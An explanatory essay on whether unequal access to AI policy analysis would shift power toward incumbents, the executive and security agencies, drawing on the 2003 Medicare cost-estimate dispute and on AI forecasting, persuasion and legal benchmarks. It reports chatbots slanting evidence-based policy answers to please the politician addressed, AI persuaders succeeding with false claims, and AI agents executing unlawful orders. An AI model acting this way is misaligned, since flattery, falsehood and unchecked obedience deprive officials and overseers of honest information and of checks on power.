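# Whether AI-enabled government analysis would shift power toward incumbents, the executive branch and national security agencies

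## What would a government AI analysis service be, and why would it matter who can use it?

A government AI analysis service is an AI system that officials can ask for policy evaluation, forecasts, strategy or legal reasoning at or above the level of human experts. Access to one could affect the balance of power inside a state, because a president or governing party that has it may come to know more than the people who check them or run against them. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this problem in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government*, and asked whether such a system might benefit incumbents (the people and parties now in office), the executive branch (the part of government that carries out the laws) or the national security agencies. Cowen was writing about an imagined system, but in July 2026 the journalist Robert Wright reported, in Nonzero's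 *Trump's Time-Release AI Power Grab*, that the Trump administration had access to Anthropic's model Mythos while the general public did not.

### The Medicare estimates of 2003

A president can have access to a forecast of a bill that legislators are denied. This happened in Washington in 2003, with a human expert in the role an AI service would fill. Congress was debating whether to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Members of Congress and their staff asked Richard Foster, a career civil servant and chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, for his office's estimates of what the proposals would cost. His superior, Thomas Scully, told him to release nothing without approval, and Scully's assistant warned him that "the consequences of insubordination are extremely severe." During the same months, Foster gave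 similar analyses to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. This account comes from *Department of Health and Human Services--Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004), a legal opinion by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress.

GAO found no sign that Scully doubted Foster's methods. Scully let the staff do the work and objected only to Congress seeing certain results. Foster later testified that Scully chose those results on a "political basis". Access also varied among senators. Scully told Foster to brief the staff of Senator Max Baucus, but Senators Mark Dayton and Edward Kennedy, who wanted similar premium estimates, got no reply.

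California Healthline's *CMS Actuary Told To Withhold From Lawmakers Cost Estimates* reported that, about five months before the final House vote, Foster estimated the Senate's version of the bill would cost $551 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which also works for Congress, put the law's cost at about $400 billion. The president's budget office published its own estimate, $534 billion, only after Congress had passed the law. Nobody can say whether the missing estimates would have changed a vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Medicare Secrecy Is Called Unethical* reported that Republicans on the House committee that later questioned Foster replied that the law required Congress to use CBO's analysis anyway. That rule determines which estimate goes into the official budget, but the missing estimates still mattered because members can consider other figures when deciding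 how to vote.

### Why information is power between branches

The United States Constitution divides government into a legislature that makes laws and approves spending, an executive under the president that carries out the laws, and courts that decide disputes about them. This separation of powers lets each branch check the others. The president can veto a bill, Congress can refuse funds, and a court can strike down a law or halt an official's action. All of these checks depend on information. A legislature that cannot work out what a bill will cost or find out what an agency has done keeps its formal powers but loses much of its ability to use them.

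Congress was in roughly that position on the budget until 1974. Alice Rivlin, CBO's first director, recalled in Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* that the president's budget office and the agencies produced the estimates and forecasts, and that Congress had no agency of its own to provide independent ones. Members relied on the executive's figures and often distrusted them. The Constitution gave Congress the power of the purse, but Rivlin said the president largely set budget priorities. Richard Nixon then refused to spend money Congress had appropriated, and that confrontation led to the act that created CBO. CBO still describes its work as an alternative to the information the executive branch supplies.

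Congress had its own forecaster, but that did not give it a right to consult the executive's forecasters, and the law on that point is unsettled. In 1909 President Taft forbade officials to answer requests from Congress except through the heads of their departments. In 1912 Congress passed an act protecting civil servants' right to give it information. The Medicare affair reopened the dispute. *Statement of Dara Corrigan*, presented for the health department's inspectors, reported that Foster had no legal authority to disclose anything to Congress independently and that the head of his agency decided what Congress received. Lawyers at the health and justice departments added that a right of disclosure could expose classified or privileged material and would weaken the president's control of his subordinates. GAO disagreed, citing a law that bars paying the salary of any official who stops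 another from communicating with Congress, and recommended that the department recover Scully's pay. The department refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Medicare Chief Should Repay Salary, Office Says*.

GAO's argument would change if an AI took Foster's place. GAO accepted that forcing the executive to disclose classified information could raise constitutional concerns, and its argument succeeded partly because nobody had asked Foster for any. If an AI service drew on intelligence reports, many of its answers would be classified from the start. GAO also distinguished technical estimates, which Congress could seek from Foster, from policy recommendations, on which the president may insist that the executive speak with one voice. An AI asked about a bill could easily give both in one reply. The law that GAO applied protects communication by an "officer or employee". Software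 is neither, so the law might not apply if a president kept the service to himself.

One part of GAO's reasoning would help Congress. Some of the analysis that members wanted from Foster did not exist yet, and GAO held that analysis nobody had done could not be part of the executive's private deliberations. Most questions to an AI are also requests for new analysis.

### Cowen's puzzles

Cowen asks the reader to suppose that AI can do at least some of five things: evaluate policies and regulations better than human analysts; sometimes outguess the prices in asset markets; devise the most effective campaign strategies for politicians; understand and manage geopolitics better than people do; and write better Supreme Court opinions, including a better ruling for any given ethical point of view. In 2023 he thought this would be a big stretch beyond the models of the day but well short of a "super-brain".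 How far current models have come has to be tested, and it differs by task.

If everyone can use the service, as anyone could use GPT-4 when Cowen wrote, few questions about political access arise. But if it is expensive, or if law, regulation or national security restricts it, somebody in government must decide who gets to use it. Most of Cowen's post is about who would have access and who could deny it. He asks whether any member of the House of Representatives could query the service, which would make every member a security risk, as if all of them had joined the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose members see secrets that most legislators do not. He supposes that the president can call the system a weapon and use it at will, and asks whether the president could also veto other people's access, including that of an election opponent. He also asks whether the security establishment could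 veto politicians' access, and whether a party that holds the presidency and both houses of Congress would have something close to a monopoly. He raises questions about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and about state governors, and wonders whether Texas would build its own model.

Cowen answers almost none of this, and his starting point is a little too optimistic. Equal access to a model does not give two people equal analysis. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) outlines a service for the president alone. He would talk to a central interface connected to separate AI agents, each drawing on classified and unclassified data. The agents might follow the cabinet, with one for State and one for Treasury, or divide the work by function, with one that briefs him and another that looks for weak points in his plans. A senator with the same underlying model but only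 public data would get a poorer forecast on any subject where the classified data mattered. So besides a login, access includes the data behind the answers, the money to ask enough questions, and permission to share the answers.

These problems also differ outside the United States. In a presidential system, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, so a president can face a legislature controlled by the other party. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, voters elect the legislature, and the prime minister needs the support of a majority there to take office and stay in it. The government therefore usually controls the votes in the main chamber, and checks come from the opposition, rebels in the governing party, coalition partners and the courts. A rule that gave "Parliament" the service could leave the opposition without access if the majority decided who could use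 it.

Cowen's questions about Britain are therefore about parties. Does the opposition get equal access, and which legal body counts as "the party in opposition"? Could someone found a small party just to get access? If a government depends on a tiny party from Northern Ireland, can that party demand the service on equal terms? This problem would be common under proportional representation, where parties win seats roughly in line with their votes and often have to govern together. Cowen suspects that coalitions would become more fragile, but that doesn't obviously follow, because a small party that would lose the service on leaving the government would have a new reason to stay.

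### Three claims, and what would count as a gain

The claims that AI will shift power toward incumbents, the executive branch and national security agencies need different evidence, and any one of them could be true while the others are false. Combining them into a single claim that AI will shift power to those who already have it makes them too vague to test.

Incumbents gain from the service if they win more often than they would have without it. A high re-election rate alone doesn't show this, because incumbents already have name recognition, staff and donors. A better test is to compare similar contests with and without unequal access. Every sitting House member is an incumbent in their own district, including members of the minority party. Giving the service to all of them and to no challengers could therefore entrench both parties while strengthening Congress against the president.

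The executive gains power, in the sense used here, when it can act with fewer effective checks. Better decisions or faster work do not count by themselves. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) start from the hypothesis that advances in AI will, without deliberate countermeasures, empower the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. They say that an executive with more AI is not inherently a problem, but they worry about losing the people and institutions able to resist it. They also observe that the executive can act as one body, while members of Congress divide by party and seldom defend their institution together. Evidence of a gain would be that a committee, judge or official who could once have stopped, altered or exposed an action no longer can, or learns of it too late. By that test, Scully's order was a small gain for the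 executive because Congress still voted, but with less information.

Cowen's question about the security agencies is whether they could deny access to people who do not work for them, such as a member of Congress, a presidential candidate or a central banker. A bigger budget or a better model of their own would make the agencies more capable, but would not by itself give them that power.

Those agencies belong to the executive, but their gain is not always the president's. If the president controlled all executive power and could direct or remove those who exercise it, as the theory of the unitary executive holds, the agencies would refuse the service to anyone he wanted refused, and their gain would be his. But if they can keep his own political advisers from using the service, or outlast him and decide what his successor's advisers may see, they take some of their new power from the president.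 Similarly, a president barred from another term could escape checks on his actions without helping his party hold the office.

### Analysis and automation

Much of the writing on AI and executive power concerns automation, which in this debate means AI that makes or carries out decisions. An analysis service tells a person what is likely to happen, or what to do, and the person decides. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes a finer distinction between four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. It notes that a machine can take over each stage to a different degree. An analysis service does the analysing and, when it recommends something, part of the selecting.

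Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) uses a similar sequence of collection, analysis and execution, and gives five ways AI could concentrate presidential power. Most depend heavily on execution. He imagines software that detects every breach of the law and starts proceedings, government messages that flood public debate, military systems too fast and opaque for anyone to oversee, and AI that applies the president's preferences to decisions throughout the bureaucracy. The fifth is that AI-enabled attacks would supply presidents with more emergencies. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the emphasis on spreading the president's views downwards is misplaced, and that the larger change would come from sending information up to a single model that helps one person decide.

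Some of the risks that O'Keefe and colleagues describe arise when AI replaces officials. AI agents could carry out an unlawful order that a civil servant might have refused, and they would never leak a scandal to the press. If AI only advises the president, the officials are still there to refuse or leak. Better forecasts would also give him an edge over Congress mainly to the extent that Congress lacks equally good ones, whereas replacing civil servants with obedient agents would strengthen him even if every member of Congress had the same model. Cowen's remark that universal access leaves few questions therefore holds fairly well for analysis but not for automation.

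Analysis also has no effect until somebody acts on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a study of a tax department whose fraud-detection model correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. An executive with a weak bureaucracy could waste excellent advice in the same way.

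The line between advising officials and replacing them can blur in practice. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* treats exclusive access to powerful AI and the replacement of officials by loyal AI as separate dangers, but notes that a leader with exclusive access could use the AI's strategic advice to bring about the replacement. In Rozenshtein's picture of immigration enforcement, human officers blindly execute what an algorithm has flagged, so its output is hardly advice. A president could come to defer to AI in a similar way. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives would override a decision they had already planned to make because of what an AI told them, and 38 percent would trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP sells such software and the figures are about business, so they are weak evidence about presidents. The Justice Department's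 lawyers have concluded that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. DiNapoli raises, but does not answer, the constitutional question of whether the president must also form his own judgment or may sign whatever the model recommends.

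## Which of these analyses can AI already do well?

AI systems can now forecast short-term public events about as well as the best human forecasters, and in text conversations they persuade strangers better than professional canvassers. These are the strongest results among the five functions Cowen listed in Marginal Revolution. Evidence that AI can evaluate policies, manage geopolitics or write court opinions better than experts is much weaker, and some evidence suggests the opposite. So if one part of government had a better model than the rest, its advantage would depend on what it used the model for.

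### Forecasting events

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an 80 percent chance to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

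ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the systems cannot have read the answers. About half the questions come from statistical series, such as economic data and records of armed conflict, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model in its sample, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller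 ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

Failing to find a difference between superforecasters and AI does not show that they are equal. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute must estimate how they would have done on later ones, and it warns that these estimates grow less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the people tested in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom revised their answers, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market. GPT-4.5 saw the current prices on market questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that beat the market price they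 were given, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast did not beat it either. On these questions, parity may only mean that humans and AI both roughly match the market.

A separate contest gives some support to the parity claim. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants predicted such things as the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly rounds, though those rounds ended in mid-2025, more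 than a year before the cup. Parity with strong individuals now looks likely on short-range questions, but parity with a good team is less certain.

Some of this resembles government work, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that the forecasting firm Mantic has worked for the British government. But the Metaculus Cup tests forecasts only four months ahead, while a ministry planning a pension reform needs forecasts over decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether AI accuracy extends to vaguer questions over long periods. ForecastBench also includes only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that most of the company's client work calls for probabilities for several outcomes, with reasons.

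These forecasts are cheap enough for a legislative committee or an opposition party to afford. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told reporters he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The firm FutureSearch sells a forecast for a few dollars and delivers it in about ten minutes, while a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

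Access to information may separate users more than price does. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without letting them search. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Always forecasting the average rate of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the models added little. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. All of these systems used public or commercially available information, so their scores don't measure how much the executive branch would gain by adding classified reports.

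### Outguessing markets

Cowen asked only that AI sometimes beat asset markets, and it probably has done so on prediction markets. One developer at the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the market Kalshi in seven months, which Hindustan Times called the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a claim by FutureSearch that it was beating the stock market by 25 percent. People who lose money with AI have less reason to tell a journalist, so we can't tell from these stories how often it works.

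AI has done badly in controlled tests of trading shares. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six small and mid-size models in 91 runs across three periods of the US stock market. No run earned a significant return beyond what the general market and broad styles of investing explained, and the shares the models chose did no better than random shares from the same sector. Larger models or more elaborate systems might do better.

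Wang also shows why earlier tests could overstate AI's ability. Many matched news to share prices by date, so a simulated trader could buy at the 4:00 close on news published at 4:05. A simple rule for trading on company headlines gained 0.32 percent per trade under that method but lost 0.067 percent once Wang used the real publication times. Models can also reproduce past share movements from their training data. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 and statistically uncertain.

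A finance ministry would like to know when a market is wrong. The Financial Times compared an AI system with market prices on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. A ministry would therefore have learned little from the system that it could not have learned from the prices.

### Evaluating policies

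Richard Foster had to estimate what a Medicare law would cost if Congress passed it. This is called a conditional forecast, and it differs from the questions on ForecastBench. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

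Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose that voters elect the Democrats because the economy is already poor, and it stays poor afterwards. A forecaster could correctly say that a weak economy is more likely if the Democrats win, even though the Democrats did nothing to weaken it. One remedy is to make forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel, but an AI could forecast them all at modest expense. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, but that no studies show how well it works.

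It is also hard to know what would count as success. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with a real country. Researchers could instead test AI on old laws whose effects are known, but a model may reproduce those effects from its training data instead of predicting them, as Luna did with 2022 share prices.

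Models can also give different assessments of the same policy, or refuse to give one. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* prompted GPT-4o-generation models for economic forecasts under different election results. GPT-4o and its smaller version predicted effects in the same direction, another model predicted much larger effects, and Claude and Gemini refused to give politically oriented predictions. Those models are old, but a budget office would still need to know whether its estimate depended on which model it used. For now, AI seems more useful for speeding up the work of someone like Foster than for replacing his judgment about what a law will cost.

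### Campaigning

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. The human persuaders included experts, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

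AI changed opinions more than any human group it was compared with. The difference was 8.2 percentage points for randomly chosen people, 5.6 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 for professional canvassers and 4.6 for elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

AI's advantage over the human debaters seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The advantage disappeared after the researchers coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them and limited it to a human pace and length. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

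In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect, and neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign could reduce the fading by holding its conversations shortly before polling day, but it would have to get voters to chat for a quarter of an hour without being paid.

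Cowen wrote about campaign strategy, which includes deciding which voters to approach, what to promise them and where to spend money. The researchers gave the AI its position and told it how to argue, so it did the work of a very good canvasser rather than a campaign manager. The experiments also did not measure votes.

### Geopolitics

Li and colleagues' question set included 34 geopolitical questions about events that happened after the models were trained. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on them (lower is better), among its best results on any subject, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, its worst. With so few questions, a few surprises can change the average a lot, so a foreign ministry should not choose a model based on these scores, though they are some reason not to assume the newest model is the best.

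AI has a clearer advantage in following events. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen says its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He estimates that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Such a system would help a foreign ministry watch countries where it has few specialists.

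Managing geopolitics requires choosing actions to which rivals will respond. Most forecasting contests cover events that forecasters cannot influence, but a president who hears that a ceasefire will probably fail can try to save it. Wargames and crisis simulations are closer to a president's task, because researchers can see what a model recommends as the other side moves. However, nobody can check those recommendations against what a real government would have done under the threat of war, so a good performance in a simulation would still be weak evidence that a model would perform well in a real crisis.

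### Court opinions

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave several AI models the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Their answers were factually correct 72 percent of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was correct less than 40 percent of the time. The Polish judges who marked the models' work said that a written decision of this kind would be "disqualified outright". The models named the wrong judicial panels and cited a provision that does not exist. *LEXam* (2025), a test built from 340 law exams, also found that models cited fictitious authorities. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

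*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reported better results for AI. Respondents compared judgments drafted by models with judgments drafted by human experts, and the paper concluded that the humans did not always match Claude 3 for structure and factual accuracy. The results may differ partly because the Indian drafts applied familiar doctrines, such as the rule that someone who consents to a risk cannot claim for the injury, while the Polish exam depended on the details of one statute.

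Neither task is much like the work of a supreme court, which mostly hears cases on which good lawyers disagree. *LEXam* also used AI to mark exam answers and found that the AI differed most from human markers where the humans disagreed with each other. Marking exams is different from deciding cases, but AI may be least reliable as a substitute for expert opinion in the cases that reach the highest courts. Cowen asked for a better ruling "for a given ethical point of view", so a fairer test would be for judges who share a view to compare AI and human opinions written from it, without knowing which was which.

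### Error, flattery and reliance

A forecasting bot can have a good average score and still make a few very bad mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a units error, and others that mistook open questions for settled ones and gave near-certain answers. For this reason, many successful builders stop their bots from giving extreme probabilities. An official who sees only one forecast, such as whether a bank will fail, gets no benefit from the bot's good record on other questions. Bots are also weak at forecasting unprecedented developments. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year.

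AI systems can also slant their answers to please their audience. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* tested prompts of the kind that German officials might use. One prompt asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported. The answer reversed when the politician the official was addressing changed from the centre-left SPD to the centre-right CDU, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Similar changes made no such difference in other cases, and the tests were small. Still, an AI with this fault could keep unwelcome findings from a president without anybody ordering it to, whereas Thomas Scully had to order his actuary to keep unwelcome estimates from Congress. Two parties using the same model could also each conclude that the evidence was on their side.

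It is hard to establish how often officials act on bad AI advice, because governments disclose little about what they ask. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used them in his role as minister. AlgorithmWatch also reports that when people asked several chatbots how to fix trade deficits, their answers included a formula matching the one behind the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025, along with warnings about its simplicity. It concedes that nobody can prove a connection.

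People are not good at spotting the errors. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Ministers, unlike those participants, have staff who can check an answer, but the staff have to check it before the minister decides.

| Function | Best evidence | What that evidence leaves untested |
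|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | AI did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as Astral Codex Ten reports | Cost estimates for real bills |
| Forecasting and markets | AI won a Metaculus Cup (Hindustan Times) but showed no skill at picking shares (Wang) | Forecasts over years; use of secret information |
| Campaign strategy | AI out-persuaded debaters and canvassers in text (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Choice of voters, promises and spending; effect on votes |
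| Geopolitics | Claude models scored from 0.102 to 0.229 on 34 questions (Li and colleagues) | Advice on what to do when a rival will respond |
| Court opinions | Models failed a Polish exam for adjudicators (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*) | Newer models; cases that divide expert judges |

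## When would access be unequal, and how large would the lead be?

One part of government could get more from AI than another because it has a better model, more money to run the model, data that others cannot see, or staff who are better at using the answers. Gaps in models and money tend to shrink as cheaper models catch up, but gaps in data and staff can last even if everyone has the same model. In late 2026, anyone limited to open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, was about three to four months behind the best public models on general tests and about half a year behind on cyber security.

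### Four sources of inequality

The most obvious gap in access comes from a restricted release, in which a developer gives a model only to chosen organisations, before or instead of the public. The Center for Internet Security's *What States Need to Know About Mythos* (2026) describes Anthropic doing this in April 2026 with a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The gap closes once the developer releases the model to everyone or a competitor matches it. But by then the developer may have a newer model to restrict, so the same users could stay ahead for years even if each advantage lasted only a few months.

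Even when everyone may use the same model, users with more money can get more from it, because developers charge for inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers, and users can often pay for more of it on a hard question. According to the blogger thezvi's post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a general index of AI capability at its most expensive setting but tied with its rivals, at 62 points, on a cheaper one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives its leading score as 65, so the extra spending seems to have bought about three points. A large budget may matter more by letting an office ask more questions. At a few dollars per forecast, comparing a policy under 1,024 combinations of circumstances would cost a few thousand dollars, which a small party could pay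 once but not for every clause of every bill.

Cheaper models would not give outsiders access to confidential government records. A tax authority can give a model individual tax returns, an intelligence agency can give it agents' reports, and a bank supervisor can give it private findings about weak banks, but an opposition party cannot do the same. These records may become more useful as models improve, because a model that can read a million tax returns will find things in them that a few analysts would miss. State and local governments also hold useful data. Michael Lai of Anthropic, cited in Hoodline (2026), points out that they run elections, benefits systems and emergency services. A governor may therefore have better records on those subjects than the president.

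Staff are the hardest of the four to judge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need expert agencies to handle complex problems, but that expertise makes the agencies' decisions hard for courts and legislators to check. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the Supreme Court's deliberations over *Chevron*, an air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo thinks AI could help courts and legislators by explaining technical material and identifying the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions, at far lower cost than human experts.

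If he is right, part of the staff gap would close as models spread. Legislators would still need people who know which assumptions to challenge, and federal agencies have had more practice with AI. They reported 3,611 uses of it in their 2025 inventory. But Caputo also notes that the federal government has been cutting its expert workforce while adopting AI, so the executive branch may be losing some of the people best able to use the models' answers.

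### What a lead in months is worth

An access lead is how long one user has a capability before another gets it. If capability doubles every D months, a user who is L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times the capability of the user behind. With a doubling time of four months, a one-month lead gives a ratio of 1.19, a three-month lead 1.68 and a four-month lead 2.0. This ratio stays the same as both users improve, provided the lead and the doubling time don't change.

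The value of D comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. It times human experts on most of its tasks and estimates how long they would need for the rest, including 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. From these times it works out the length of task that a model would complete half the time. METR (2026) found that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Four months is about 122 days, which is close to the middle figure. The choice matters little for short leads and a great deal for long ones:

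| Lead | D = 89 days | D = 4 months | D = 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 3 months | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.38 |
| 4 months | 2.58 | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| 9 months | 8.44 | 4.76 | 2.63 |

These figures illustrate the argument but do not measure how well AI gives policy advice. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and a computer can check whether the model succeeded. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels, and AI did worse on messier tasks. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by May 2026.

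A model that can complete tasks twice as long does not necessarily give advice that is twice as good. Several months of progress have brought a much smaller gain in forecasting than in task length. In October 2025, AI systems' Brier score on ForecastBench was about a quarter worse than the superforecasters'. By July 2026, they had probably reached parity. Over those nine months, the formula with D = 4 gives a 4.76-fold increase in task length.

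Timing can make a small lead important. Richard Foster had his Medicare estimate about five months before the final House vote. If an AI had produced it, legislators with a model four months behind could have matched it about a month before they voted, but those with a model nine months behind could not have matched it until after the bill was law. The older models would have given them a weaker estimate sooner, which is good enough for some questions. A lead is therefore worth most when a decision is due soon and only the newer model can do the analysis.

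Leads from different sources can also add up. Suppose a president gets a model two months before the public does, and open-weight models take another three months to match it. A party that relies on open-weight models is then five months behind him, which gives a factor of 2.4 with D = 4.

### Will the gap close?

Those who expect AI to spread quickly can point to how closely open-weight models follow the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

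For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Developers may have had closed models this capable before releasing them, so a government with early access could have a longer lead than these dates suggest.

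Ordinary users, including opposition researchers, can also get very good closed models cheaply. thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that anyone could pay $20 a month to use GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains." Brown works for the company that sells the model, and most of the feedback thezvi collected was negative, partly because the model was poor at working out what users wanted.

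Open-weight models have stayed close behind the leading models for some time, but the gap has not been narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka calculated lags at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3, which show no clear trend.

The lag could also grow. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. American developers have also made it harder to train other models on the outputs of theirs, a technique called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that these pressures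 could widen the lag to an estimated nine months, though some Chinese developers deny that they depended on distillation.

Governments are most likely to restrict models over cyber security, where the lag is already longer. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

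Half a year is still a short time for a government to rely on secrecy. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Once anyone can download a model like that, there is less reason to keep an equally capable closed model from a legislature. A government might respond by restricting open-weight models too. So far, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not seem to cover them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

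On present evidence, a legislature or party that can use only open-weight models will probably stay several months behind in general analysis, which would often be tolerable. A lasting gap is more likely to come from exclusive data, such as the president's intelligence reports, because no competitor will release a substitute for it.

### What a state, city or small party could use instead

When the best model is restricted, a governor with what Cowen called "a pressing query" in Marginal Revolution can usually still buy a public one. The California Governor's Office (2026) announced in June that state agencies could buy Anthropic's Claude at half price, with free staff training, and that cities and counties could get the same discount. Anthropic also offered states credits for finding and fixing software flaws, but according to Hoodline these applied to its public products, not to Mythos.

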